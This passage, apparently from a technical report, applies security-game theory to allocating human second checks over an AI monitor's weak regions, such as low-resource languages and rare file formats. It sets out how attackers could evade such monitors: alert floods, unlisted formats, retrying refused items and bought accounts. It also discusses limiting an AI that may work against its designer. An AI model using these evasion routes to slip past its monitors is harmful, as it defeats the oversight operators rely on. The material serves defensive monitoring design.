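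An attacker could also trigger a surge of alerts to keep reviewers busy, a tactic security researchers call informational denial of service. *RADAMS* (2021) studies how to manage alerts and analysts' attention under such attacks. Reserving reviews for each region limits the damage because a flood of alerts in one region can't use up the reviews reserved for another.

Review queues can grow even when nobody is trying to fill them. In one experiment, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* replaced random audits with audits of the answers on which two automated scorers disagreed most. The target audit rate was 5%, but the scorers disagreed more as training changed the model, and the rate rose to 8.2%. The model showed no sign of evading these audits on a large scale. An operator that sends every item above a fixed score to reviewers should expect similar drift, and should either adjust the threshold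 regularly or budget for the extra reviews.

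## Testing the allocation against wrong assumptions about the attacker

When every region takes the same resources to cover, the minimax allocation in the invented example gives Region C 33% coverage and Region D 67%, and 20% of bad items get through in each. The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the coverage, can reach every region and picks the best one to attack. It also assumes that the measured miss rates are right and that the list of regions is complete. The plan works nearly as well if the attacker sees less or reasons worse than assumed, but it can work much worse if a miss rate is wrong or a region is missing from the list.

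### When the attacker can't see the coverage

If the attacker can't see the coverage, the two sides in effect move at the same time, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium instead of a Stackelberg one. The two can call for different strategies, as in this small game from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

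| | Column c | Column d |
|---|---|---|
| Row a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row a always gives the row player more than row b, so a column player who can't see the choice expects row a and picks column c. The row player then gets 1. If the row player can visibly commit to a coin toss between the rows, columns c and d become equally good for the column player. Assuming the column player breaks the tie in the row player's favour, the row player gets 2.5.

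For security games, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that a defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. They also proved that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best expected payoff. If there are several, the defender can use any of them, whichever equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

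Air marshals don't meet the condition on guards, because they have to fly round trips and can't protect only the outbound flight. For each of many settings, the researchers generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets to test how much this matters. With one attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of possible schedules grew. An operator that can assign each check to a single region does meet the condition.

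Disagreement is much more common when the attacker strikes several targets at once. In one example, the defender has one guard for three targets and the attacker strikes two of them. An attack on Target 1 costs the defender 11, or 10 if the guard is there. An attack on either of the others costs 3, or nothing if the guard is there. If the attacker can see the coverage, the defender should guard Target 1 two thirds of the time, which is just enough to make him attack the other two targets instead. If he can't see it, guarding Target 1 doesn't influence his choice and saves only 1 if he strikes there, so the defender should leave it unguarded.

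That disagreement arises because the defender's losses differ from the attacker's gains. In a zero-sum game, where one side loses exactly what the other gains, the Stackelberg, Nash and minimax solutions coincide, so the operator's guarantee does not depend on what the attacker sees. In the invented example, an attacker who has studied the coverage succeeds 20% of the time, and so does one who goes straight to Region D after hearing only that the monitor reads rare formats badly.

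If an operator covers Region D completely to exploit an attacker's ignorance, the attacker may guess this and go to Region C, where he would succeed 30% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker chooses C two thirds of the time and D one third, so a point of coverage is equally valuable to the operator in both regions.

The operator also may not need to estimate the chance that its coverage has leaked. Korzhyk and colleagues modelled a defender who is unsure whether the attacker can observe its strategy. If a strategy is an equilibrium strategy both in the Stackelberg game, where the attacker observes it, and in the Nash game, where the attacker doesn't, it remains one whatever the probability of observation.

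### When the attacker chooses badly

Real attackers make mistakes. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) describes quantal response models, in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. Fitting these models requires data on attackers' choices, and Kim and colleagues list learning attacker models from limited records as an open problem for AI oversight.

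Suppose, as an extreme case, that the attacker picks one of the four invented regions at random. Under the minimax allocation, he succeeds 11.75% of the time. The best plan against him would cover Region D completely and lower this to 9.25%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. But if that plan were used against a skilled attacker, he would pick Region C, and his success rate would be 10 percentage points higher than under the minimax allocation.

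The 20% limit on losses holds for a careless attacker only if the game is zero-sum. Suppose a successful attack in Region B does the operator five times as much harm as one elsewhere but is worth no more to the attacker. A careful attacker still attacks C or D, where the expected loss is 0.20. A careless one who attacks B causes an expected loss of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The operator should therefore also calculate its own loss in every region, including those a careful attacker would avoid.

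### Attitudes to risk

An attacker may also care about risk, not only his average gain. A risk-averse attacker prefers a likely small gain to an unlikely large one with the same expected value. Qian and colleagues cite research which found that terrorist groups tend to be risk-averse, though the people who carry out their attacks may not be.

This can badly hurt a defender who ignores it. In the paper's example, a defender has one guard for two targets:

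| Target | Attacker's payoff, guard present | Attacker's payoff, guard absent | Defender's payoff, guard present | Defender's payoff, guard absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | *x* |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The standard solution guards Target 1 40% of the time and Target 2 60% of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0.2 at either target, but a risk-averse attacker prefers Target 1, where he has a 60% chance of winning 1 instead of a 40% chance of winning 2. The defender's expected payoff there is 0.4 + 0.6*x*, or −59.6 if *x* is −100. Always guarding Target 1 would send the attacker to Target 2 and limit the defender's loss to 1.

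In a zero-sum game, the plan that minimizes the damage at the worst target is the best one even if the defender doesn't know the attacker's attitude to risk. The defender's worst target is the one with the highest expected gain for the attacker, so an attacker who is indifferent to risk will choose it. An attacker with any other attitude can do at most equal damage. In simulations with 50 targets, the plan designed for unknown risk attitudes beat the standard one by less as the games came closer to zero-sum, and the two tied when the games were exactly zero-sum.

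If every success is worth the same to the attacker, he will choose the region with the highest chance of success, whatever his attitude to risk. That attitude can affect his choice when success is worth more in some regions than in others. In the earlier variant where success in Region B was worth five times as much, the minimax allocation left the attacker a 4.4% chance of success in B or a 22% chance in C or D. A cautious attacker would choose C or D and a risk-seeking one would choose B, but the operator's expected loss is 0.22 either way if it values successes as the attacker does.

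### When the attacker can't choose everything

Some attackers can't reach every region, and an operator that ignores this may waste checks. Brown and colleagues built this limit into threat screening games, their model of passenger screening. A passenger's category consists of a flight and a risk level. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) explains that the attacker chooses the flight, but chance determines his risk level. In the original model he also chooses when to arrive and what kind of weapon to carry, and some combinations of machines detect a given weapon better than others.

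The attacker doesn't control his risk level, and the screener knows only how likely each level is. For each level, the screener calculates the expected loss if the attacker makes his best choice of everything he does control. It then chooses the plan that minimizes the average of these losses, weighted by the probability of each level.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on random zero-sum games, most of them with five risk levels, 10 combinations of machines and three attack methods. Screening by both risk level and flight kept its advantage whatever the number of flights. The ideal plan sometimes required fractions of passengers that no real assignment could deliver, so their algorithm searches for a nearby plan that can be carried out. In the games they tested, this plan protected passengers as well as the ideal one did. Sinha and colleagues later handled 280 flights, compared with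 about 110 for the earlier algorithm, by accepting a loss of less than 1.5% in plan quality. These experiments compare plans on invented payoffs, so they don't measure how much safer an airport would be.

An operator could use the same approach with account age. Suppose new accounts send 20% of the traffic in each invented region, but 90% of attackers use new accounts. Every item takes the same effort to check, and the operator can check 4% of all items. If the operator ignores account age, the minimax allocation lets 6.7% of bad items through in Regions C and D. If the operator minimizes the weighted average instead, an attacker's best chance of success is 2% with a new account and 23% with an established one, an average of 4.1%.

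The improvement depends on attackers being unable to choose their type of account. If they can buy or steal established accounts, 23% of their bad items will get through, more than three times as many as if the operator had ignored account age. The airport model has a similar weakness. Its risk level depends partly on membership in TSA PreCheck, a programme in which passengers volunteer for a background check in return for faster screening, so an attacker with a clean record might lower his own risk level by joining. An operator should be most willing to rely on traits that it assigns, such as the tasks it gives an untrusted model.

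### When a miss rate is wrong

The minimax allocation in the equal-cost example assumes that the monitor misses 60% of bad items in Region D. If it actually misses 90%, second checks still cover only 67% of the missed items, so the region's final miss rate is 30% instead of 20%. An operator that knew the true rate would give Region C 25% coverage and Region D 75%, and 22.5% of bad items would get through in each region.

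In a region that gets second checks, the share of attacks that gets through is proportional to the miss rate, so if the true miss rate is 1.5 times the estimate, that share will also be 1.5 times its estimate. In a region without second checks, a moderate error may do no harm. Region B's miss rate could rise from 5% to 20% before B became as attractive to the attacker as C and D. Above 20%, the attacker would move to B and face no second checks.

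One precaution is to plan with the upper end of each confidence interval instead of the estimate. Suppose the operator tested 400 bad items in Region C and found 120 misses, but tested only 10 in Region D and found six. The 95% confidence intervals reach up to about 35% and 88%. Putting those figures into the coverage formula moves some checks from C to D:

| Planned on | Coverage of C | Coverage of D | Worst-region miss rate if the estimates are right | Worst-region miss rate if D's true rate is 90% |
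|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 33% | 67% | 20% | 30% |
| Upper bounds | 28% | 72% | 21.5% | 25.6% |

The precaution costs 1.5 percentage points if the estimates are right and saves 4.4 if Region D is as bad as feared.

Planning on the upper bounds works here because Region C's miss rate is known much more precisely than D's. If the operator had tested only 40 items in C and found 12 misses, C's upper bound would be 47%, or 1.57 times its estimate, while D's is only 1.47 times its estimate. Planning on the bounds would then move checks from D to C, and a true miss rate of 90% in D would let 31% through instead of 30%. The shift depends on how large the uncertainty is relative to each estimate, because multiplying the miss rates in C and D by the same factor leaves their coverage unchanged.

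Planning on upper bounds also shifts checks towards regions that the operator has barely tested. Suppose there are 10 more small regions, each with five tests and no misses. Each could have a miss rate as high as 45%. If the operator plans on that figure for the new regions and uses the estimates for C and D, the 10 regions take 70% of the budget, Region C gets nothing and coverage of D falls to 30%. If the new regions' true miss rates are only 5%, planning on 45% has raised the worst-region miss rate from 20% to 42%. Running about 50 more tests in each new region would usually be a better use of money.

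Testing Region D more thoroughly helps for the same reason. If 100 tests gave 60 misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 70%. Even at that rate, the original allocation would let through only 23%, so there would be little left to guard against.

Researchers on security games have taken a similar precaution by assuming that each of the attacker's payoffs lies somewhere in an interval. In Qian and colleagues' simulations, where the error was a mistaken view of the attacker's attitude to risk, this did better than trusting the estimates but worse than planning for that specific error. An operator that suspects a specific problem, such as a test set that is too easy in every region, should model that problem instead of widening every interval separately.

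Traffic forecasts can also be wrong. In *Staying Ahead of the Game*, Mc Carthy, Vayanos and Tambe extended threat screening games to airports that know how many passengers will fly but not when they will arrive. They tested plans on 10,000 simulated arrival patterns in each of 30 trials. Plans based on average arrivals broke their own capacity constraints in 98% of cases, while plans designed for a range of arrivals did so in 0.5%. The plans based on averages still did much worse after the researchers repaired them by making passengers wait or sending them to any team with room. Few days are average in every region, so an operator that plans second checks around an average day should expect similar problems.

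### When a region is missing from the list

The minimax guarantee applies only to regions that the operator has listed. Suppose an attacker finds an unlisted format in which the monitor misses 90% of bad items, and the sorting software misclassifies it as English prose. The items get Region A's coverage, which is zero, so 90% get through while the operator still reports a worst-region miss rate of 20%. A leftover class for unfamiliar items helps only if the software puts them there.

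Checking a small random sample of all traffic doesn't depend on the list or the sorting. In the earlier example with equal costs per item, the operator used a tenth of its budget to check a random 0.4% of all items. If an attacker sends 100 bad items in a format that the monitor can't read at all, these checks have a 33% chance of finding at least one. The attacker would have to send about 750 for that chance to reach 95%. Random checks at this rate will hardly deter anyone, but they can reveal a gap that nobody thought to test. If they find even one such item, the operator should test the format directly instead of waiting for more.

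Random checks are much worse at revealing that a known region's miss rate has changed. If one item in 1,000 is bad, the 60 random checks made in Region B per 100,000 items will usually find no bad items. Running fresh test items through the monitor reveals a change much sooner.

### Secret schedules and published odds

An operator could also try to protect itself by hiding its schedule. Suppose reviewers follow a fixed six-day rota, with four days on Region D and two on Region C. An attacker who knows nothing about the rota succeeds 20% of the time, as he would against random checks with the same coverage. But if he learns it, he can send Region D items on the days reviewers work on C and succeed 60% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that the rota has leaked, his expected success rate is 24%.

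Drawing lots before each shift keeps the rate at 20% even if the operator publishes the probabilities. If the operator keeps them secret, some attackers will probably choose regions that are worse for them, but the plan doesn't rely on this. Publishing the probabilities may deter people who would otherwise underestimate their chance of getting caught.

There is a case for announcing exactly where the checks will be. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that police should announce their locations when patrols are few, and keep them secret when patrols are plentiful or fines are high relative to the benefit of speeding. Suppose one patrol can watch one of 10 roads and speeding is worth $20 to each driver. With a $100 fine and a secret location, the expected fine is $10 and everyone speeds, so announcing the location would stop speeding on that one road.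 With a $300 fine, the expected fine is $30, so secrecy stops speeding on all 10 roads, while an announcement would let drivers speed on the other nine.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, reach a related conclusion about intermittent periods of intense policing. Checks that are too sparse to deter anyone when spread evenly may deter some people when concentrated. The paper finds support for this theory in Belgian traffic data.

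In the speeding example, the announcement helps because drivers stay on their usual road. Some people who misuse an AI model are also unlikely to switch, such as those who write harmful requests in the only language they speak. An operator might deter them by announcing a month of heavy checks in that language. A strategic attacker would read the announcement and switch to inputs it doesn't cover, so the operator shouldn't take checks for the campaign from the random coverage that limits this attacker's options.

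### Whether planning for the worst wastes checks

In the equal-cost example, the minimax allocation spends two thirds of the budget on a region with 1% of the traffic. If no strategic attacker appears, most of that money would have done more good in Region A. Shan and Zhuang report similar criticism of game theory in counterterrorism, namely that it overestimates terrorists' knowledge and computing ability and often protects against only the few most damaging attacks.

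Shan and Zhuang's reply was the objective described earlier, which blends the expected losses from both kinds of attacker. One of their main examples, in which a non-strategic attacker strikes New York or Chicago with equal probability, shows what each mistake costs. Their figures imply these expected property losses:

| Government's plan | Attacker is non-strategic | Attacker is strategic |
|---|---|---|
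| Assumes a non-strategic attacker | $7.5 million | $57.0 million |
| Assumes a strategic attacker | $20.9 million | $20.9 million |

The plan for a non-strategic attacker defends only New York and Chicago, so a strategic attacker would hit San Francisco. The game-theoretic plan, which assumes a strategic attacker, spreads the money over six cities and in this case also hedges more. It wastes $13.4 million if the attacker isn't strategic and saves $36.1 million if he is, which explains the 73% threshold mentioned earlier.

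The same blended objective gives three plans for the equal-cost monitoring example. If strategic attackers send less than about 1.6% of the bad items, the operator should put all of its second checks in Region A. Between 1.6% and 2.9%, it should use the earlier compromise, which covers half of Region A and half of Region D. Above 2.9%, it should use the full minimax allocation.

An operator is unlikely to know the share of strategic attackers to within a percentage point. If its best guess is anywhere near 3%, it should choose the minimax allocation, because a wrong guess then does less damage. If the true share is 1%, minimax raises the expected share of misses by about 0.4 percentage points compared with the plan that covers only Region A. Choosing the Region A plan instead would raise the expected share of misses by 3.3 percentage points if the true share is 10%.

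## Improving, converting or closing regions the monitor reads poorly

Second checks compensate for a monitor's weaknesses but don't remove them. An operator can also train the monitor on the inputs it reads badly, convert those inputs to a form it reads well, limit what the model may do with them, or refuse them.

### What each remedy gains in the invented example

Suppose training could halve the monitor's miss rate in Region C or Region D. Alternatively, a converter could turn 80% of Region D's items into plain English and leave the rest unreadable. If the monitor misses 2% of the bad items in plain English and 60% of the unreadable ones, it would miss 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6% of the region's bad items. The table gives the worst-region miss rate after the operator recalculates the minimax allocation. All of these figures are invented.

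| Change | Every region costs the same to check | Every item costs the same to check | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Halve the miss rate in D | 15% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Halve the miss rate in C | 12% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Convert D | 9.4% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Convert D, refuse what doesn't convert | 4.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Refuse all of D | 4.3% | 4.8% | 1% |

Halving the miss rate in Region C helps more than halving it in D, even though the monitor reads D worse. When regions cost the same, second checks already cover two thirds of D but only a third of C, so improving C frees more of the budget. Without second checks, improving D would help more, because an attacker would stay in D until its miss rate fell to C's.

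Refusing Region D is most attractive when items in every region cost the same to check. But in that case the operator can already check most of D's small traffic, and halving the miss rate in C does almost as much good without turning anyone away.

### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Collecting labelled examples in every language would be very expensive. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to avoid this by training a small classifier on 13 languages. To choose them, they translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a language model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers. They averaged these representations to get one point per language, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the points into eight groups. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group and trained the classifier on safety examples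 translated into them.

They then tested it on 11 low-resource languages that it had not been trained on. The larger version's average F1 over six benchmarks ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, compared with 86.3 in English. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a small part of the 100 languages.

The averages also hide larger differences in miss rates. Some of the benchmarks contain only harmful items, so there can be no false alarms and the miss rate is 1 − F1/(2 − F1). On StrongReject, one of these, F1 fell from 96.4 in English to 91.3 in Hausa, so the miss rate more than doubled, from 7% to 16%.

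Training in a related language can work about as well as training in the language itself. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. In Assamese, training on the language itself did slightly better than training on Hindi, at 84.7 against 83.9. The benefit of training on a language from the same group varied. Hindi training scored 3.6 points higher than Chinese training in six Indian languages, while Chinese training led by only 0.8 points in six East and Southeast Asian ones. Training on both did best in each group, so adding languages may matter as much as choosing them by group.

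Both the training data and the non-English versions of these benchmarks came from machine translation. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of questions about local norms that Bansal and Mishra describe as naturally collected, the larger version's F1 was 56.8, which implies a miss rate of 60%. The smaller version missed 47%. Bansal and Mishra counted every question as harmful, so some of these misses may be debatable, but the result is a reason not to trust translated tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* checks for multilingual failures with an outside benchmark, which is a more independent test because it was built from different English texts. That benchmark still consists largely of translations, as does HaloGuard's training data.

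Operators can also generate training examples for rare formats. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a file-type identification system that now recognizes more than 200 types, up from about 100. For types with few public examples, Google used its Gemini model to translate existing files from one format to another. A monitor's developers could do the same with files they have already labelled as harmful or harmless, provided they check that the translated harmful files still contain the harmful part.

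Another option is to use a more capable monitor. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 monitors that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. They translated only the user's request. When the request was in Amharic, the share of attacks missed by one 9-billion-parameter monitor rose by 7.4 percentage points, and the share of harmless steps blocked by a 30-billion-parameter monitor rose by 5.0 points. Results for the strongest commercial models barely changed.

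The monitors' stable verdicts across languages don't prove that they read every language well. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so it was apparently judging the action alone. Its stability would be a poor reason to trust it in a task where the request determines whether an action is harmful.

### Converting items before the monitor reads them

Facebook used conversion in Myanmar, where most devices displayed Burmese with an encoding called Zawgyi. Zawgyi uses the same range of character codes as the international standard, Unicode, but arranges them differently, so the same sequence of codes can be sensible text in one encoding and garbled in the other. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* explains that the company trained a model to estimate which encoding a writer had used, and converted Zawgyi to Unicode before running its hate speech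 classifiers. The estimate was less accurate for short messages.

Unlike conversion between encodings, translation between languages can't preserve the exact words, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested toxic-language detectors in 17 languages, comparing classification of the original text with classification after translation into English. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen toxic item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

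In 13 of 16 languages, translation beat classifiers that had not trained on similar data. AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.57 to 0.67 in Thai. Against classifiers trained on data from the same source, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

Four of translation's 13 wins were in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where AUC stayed below 0.5 even after translation. At that level the detector is worse than guessing and no use as a monitor. The labels may be faulty, because all four languages came from one dataset, on which Hindi also scored below 0.5. Without these four languages, translation won nine of 12 comparisons.

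The gains from translation also tended to be larger for languages with more data and better translation systems, so conversion may help least in Region C. Judging by the English scores in the African-language tests by Abdullahi and colleagues, perfect translation could add about 12 points of F1 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and nothing for PolyGuard. Some languages may lack a usable translator. Google Translate's output in Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, was so poor that the researchers dropped the language.

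English may also be the wrong language to convert to, because it was the least safe language for some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. An operator should therefore measure the miss rate after conversion rather than assume it will equal Region A's.

A translator based on a chatbot may refuse to translate toxic text. In *Translate, then Detect*, a model with extra training on translation produced valid translations of all the refused texts that human annotators examined, but the training could reduce detection accuracy in languages with little data. With any translator, the operator should run a second check on text that doesn't get translated. If the software instead passes an empty translation to the monitor, the monitor will probably classify it as harmless.

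The operator also has to decide whether the model should receive the original or the converted item. If the monitor reads a translation while the model reads the original, a translation error can hide something harmful from the monitor. Giving both the translation avoids this problem, but translation errors then reach the model too and make its answers worse for honest users. As a compromise, the operator can run the monitor on both versions and act if either is flagged, which catches more bad items but also raises more false alarms.

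### Limiting what the model may do

An operator could let a model answer questions in Region D but not run code or send email there. This lowers the value of a successful attack, not the miss rate. In the earlier equal-cost variant where success in D was worth a third as much as elsewhere, the attacker's best expected gain fell from 0.20 to 0.12. If limits in both C and D had that effect, the formula would give

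*t* = (2 − 1) / (1/0.1 + 1/0.2) = 0.067.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how much discretion a designer should give an AI that may be working against them. Its main example is medical treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving the patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit from treatment, but not which patients. The AI may be able to tell which patients would benefit, but it may want either the best or the worst result for the designer.

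The designer can fix the share of each group that gets treatment, leaving the AI to choose the patients, and can also restrict the AI's information about them. Fudenberg and Liang represent the restriction on information as limits on how high or low the chance of benefit can be among any patients the AI can single out.

Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit. If the AI has full information and treats 4/9 of the group, the designer gets 4/9 if it picks the right patients and −4/9 if it picks only those whom treatment would harm. A cautious designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best values this at

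5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9,

which is worse than treating nobody.

Now suppose the AI can use its information to identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any set of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit. The designer lets it treat 1/6 of the group. In the best case, everyone treated benefits, for a payoff of 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and two thirds are harmed, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted value is now 1/36, so it's worth using the AI.

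With full information, limiting the number of treatments can't improve this trade-off, because each unit of best-case gain adds a unit of worst-case loss. Restricting information can improve it if the restriction is asymmetric. In a group that treatment would usually harm, the AI should be able to learn who will clearly benefit but not who will clearly suffer. In a group that treatment would usually help, the restriction should be reversed.

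The designer should also rely on the AI in some groups and ignore it in others. In an example with three age groups, treatment would help 4/9 of the youngest, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop relying on the AI for the oldest group, then the middle one and finally the youngest. They drop the groups with rates farthest from 1/2 first, because at 1/2 the designer has no idea whether to treat. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that it can be rational to hand over particular types of problem to a moderately misaligned AI, but that handing over everything requires near-perfect alignment.

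An operator who halves the number of tasks a model may do in Region D halves both the good and the harm the model can do there. Withholding passwords or customer records that the task doesn't need could reduce the harm by much more than the good. It also makes sense to set these limits separately for each region.

The ranking of groups doesn't apply to monitored systems. It depends on how uncertain the designer would be without the AI, and the designer in this model never inspects individual decisions, so there is no monitor or miss rate. An operator can rely on an AI in a region far from the 1/2 threshold if the monitor works well there. The model also assumes a single decision, known rates of benefit, and an AI that is either wholly aligned or wholly opposed. An operator sees many decisions and can tighten its limits after a bad one, but it rarely knows what share of the tasks in a region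 would be harmful. Many of an operator's attackers are also human users, who choose the tasks themselves.

### Refusing Region D

If the operator refuses everything in Region D, the attacker's next choice is Region C. When every region costs the same to check, the whole budget can go to C and B. The formula gives

*t* = (2 − 1) / (1/0.3 + 1/0.05) = 4.3%,

with 86% coverage of C and 14% of B. The worst-region miss rate falls from 20% to 4.3%, and the operator refuses 1% of its traffic.

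This assumes that the software recognizes every Region D item. Suppose it misclassifies a fifth of them as English prose, which gets no second checks. The monitor misses 60% of those, so 0.2 × 60% = 12% of the attacker's items get through. Checking more than 60% of Region C would then not help against this attacker, who would do better using Region D.

Even 12% underestimates the attacker's chance of success if refusals have no consequences. An attacker whose item is refused can keep trying until the filter misses one, and that item then has a 60% chance of getting past the monitor. An attacker who knows of a format that the filter always misses doesn't need to retry. The operator should therefore count repeated refusals against an account, but not so strictly that it suspends an honest user who is struggling to upload a file.

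A region that carries only 1% of traffic may carry nearly everything that some people send. In slides for a Unicode conference, Carr, Hoffman and Swartz showed that 78.7% of the Burmese search queries Google received in mid-2017 were very probably in the Zawgyi encoding. Zawgyi was rare worldwide, but a service that refused it would have shut out most people who wrote in Burmese. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface option to new users but kept accepting and converting Zawgyi text. An operator that wants to close a region should find out who uses it and offer them a converter before refusing their files.

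### A default rule for unclassified items

The operator needs a rule for items the software is unsure about. If the 20% of Region D items that the filter overlooked went to the leftover class instead of Region A, second checks could reach them. Assuming this class takes as much checking to cover as any other region, the minimax allocation would cover 71% of Region C and 29% of the leftover class, and the worst-region miss rate would fall from 12% to 8.6%.

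*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that computes a probability for each file type from a file's contents. It ignores file names and other labels, which senders can omit or fake. Each type has its own confidence threshold, chosen so that about 99% of the files assigned to that type belong there. If no type reaches its threshold, Magika labels the file only as text or unknown.

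The file-type classifier's average F1 across file types was 99%, but it scored 94% on random bytes and 84% on random text, so it was worse at recognizing files that fit no known type. The researchers also removed any file from VirusTotal, one of their two sources, that an antivirus program had flagged. An operator should test its own filter on files that someone has deliberately made hard to identify.

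The right rule for leftover items, such as files whose type can't be identified, depends on how many there are. *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024) reports that Magika reduced unidentified files to 3% in Google's services, where it sends files to the appropriate scanners. Suppose leftover items made up 3% of all the invented traffic, all drawn from Region A, and the monitor missed 60% of the bad ones. If every item takes the same effort to check, the worst-region miss rate would rise from 6.7% to 20%. Refusing all leftover items would bring the rate back to 6.7%, but would turn away three times as much traffic as closing Region D.

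A better sequence is to try conversion first, then check what remains, and refuse only where a miss could do serious damage. Carr and colleagues suggested trying both the converted and the unconverted text for searches in an uncertain encoding, and a monitor can do the same with an unclassified message. For messages that remain unclassified, the operator could allow ordinary conversation, subject to second checks, but refuse to let an agent open an unidentified file and act on its contents.

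### The burden on honest users

When every item takes the same resources to check, the minimax allocation sends 78% of Region C's unflagged items to a second check and none of Region A's. Someone who sends five messages in a Region C language is nearly certain to have at least one inspected. An English speaker's message is inspected only if the monitor flags it or the operator happens to draw it in a small random sample. In the earlier invented figures, the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of harmless items in Region C, compared with 0.5% in Region A.

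Speakers of these languages may already get less help from the model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with versions whose refusal mechanism the researchers had disabled. The researchers asked harmless questions that look dangerous, in English and five other languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and many of them also gained less protection. Refusals explained only part of the loss, because the safety-trained models also gave less informative answers. The study examined training, not monitoring, but an operator that adds heavy checks in these languages adds to an existing burden.

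The fairness objection to this allocation is that language often correlates with nationality or ethnicity, so the operator watches some groups more closely because of a weakness in its own product. An operator can reply that it sets coverage by measured miss rates, not by a belief that these users behave worse. Checking less would also protect people who read those languages less from harmful material. Facebook's first priority in its work on Zawgyi was to make sure its systems could detect such material.

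The operator could cap the burden on users by promising never to check more than half the items in any region, but the worst-region miss rate would then rise from 6.7% to 30%. Improving the monitor works much better. If the monitor's miss rate in Region C were 15% instead of 30%, the operator could keep the share of bad items getting through at 6.7% while checking 56% of unflagged items there. With a miss rate of 7.5%, it would need to check only 11%. The reply about measured miss rates is therefore convincing only while the operator is working to lower them. If it leaves the monitor unchanged for years because second checks are good enough, its users bear a burden that more training could have reduced.

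Privacy is a separate objection, since the operator could treat everyone equally by reading everyone's messages. The operator can have an AI model do most second checks, remove names before a person reads anything, and delete items that pass. It can also publish its coverage for each region without weakening the minimax allocation. But an AI checker may misread the same languages as the monitor, and people in Region C would then lose privacy for little added protection. Before relying on an AI checker, the operator should have speakers of those languages test it on items written for the purpose, so that the test uses no user's messages.
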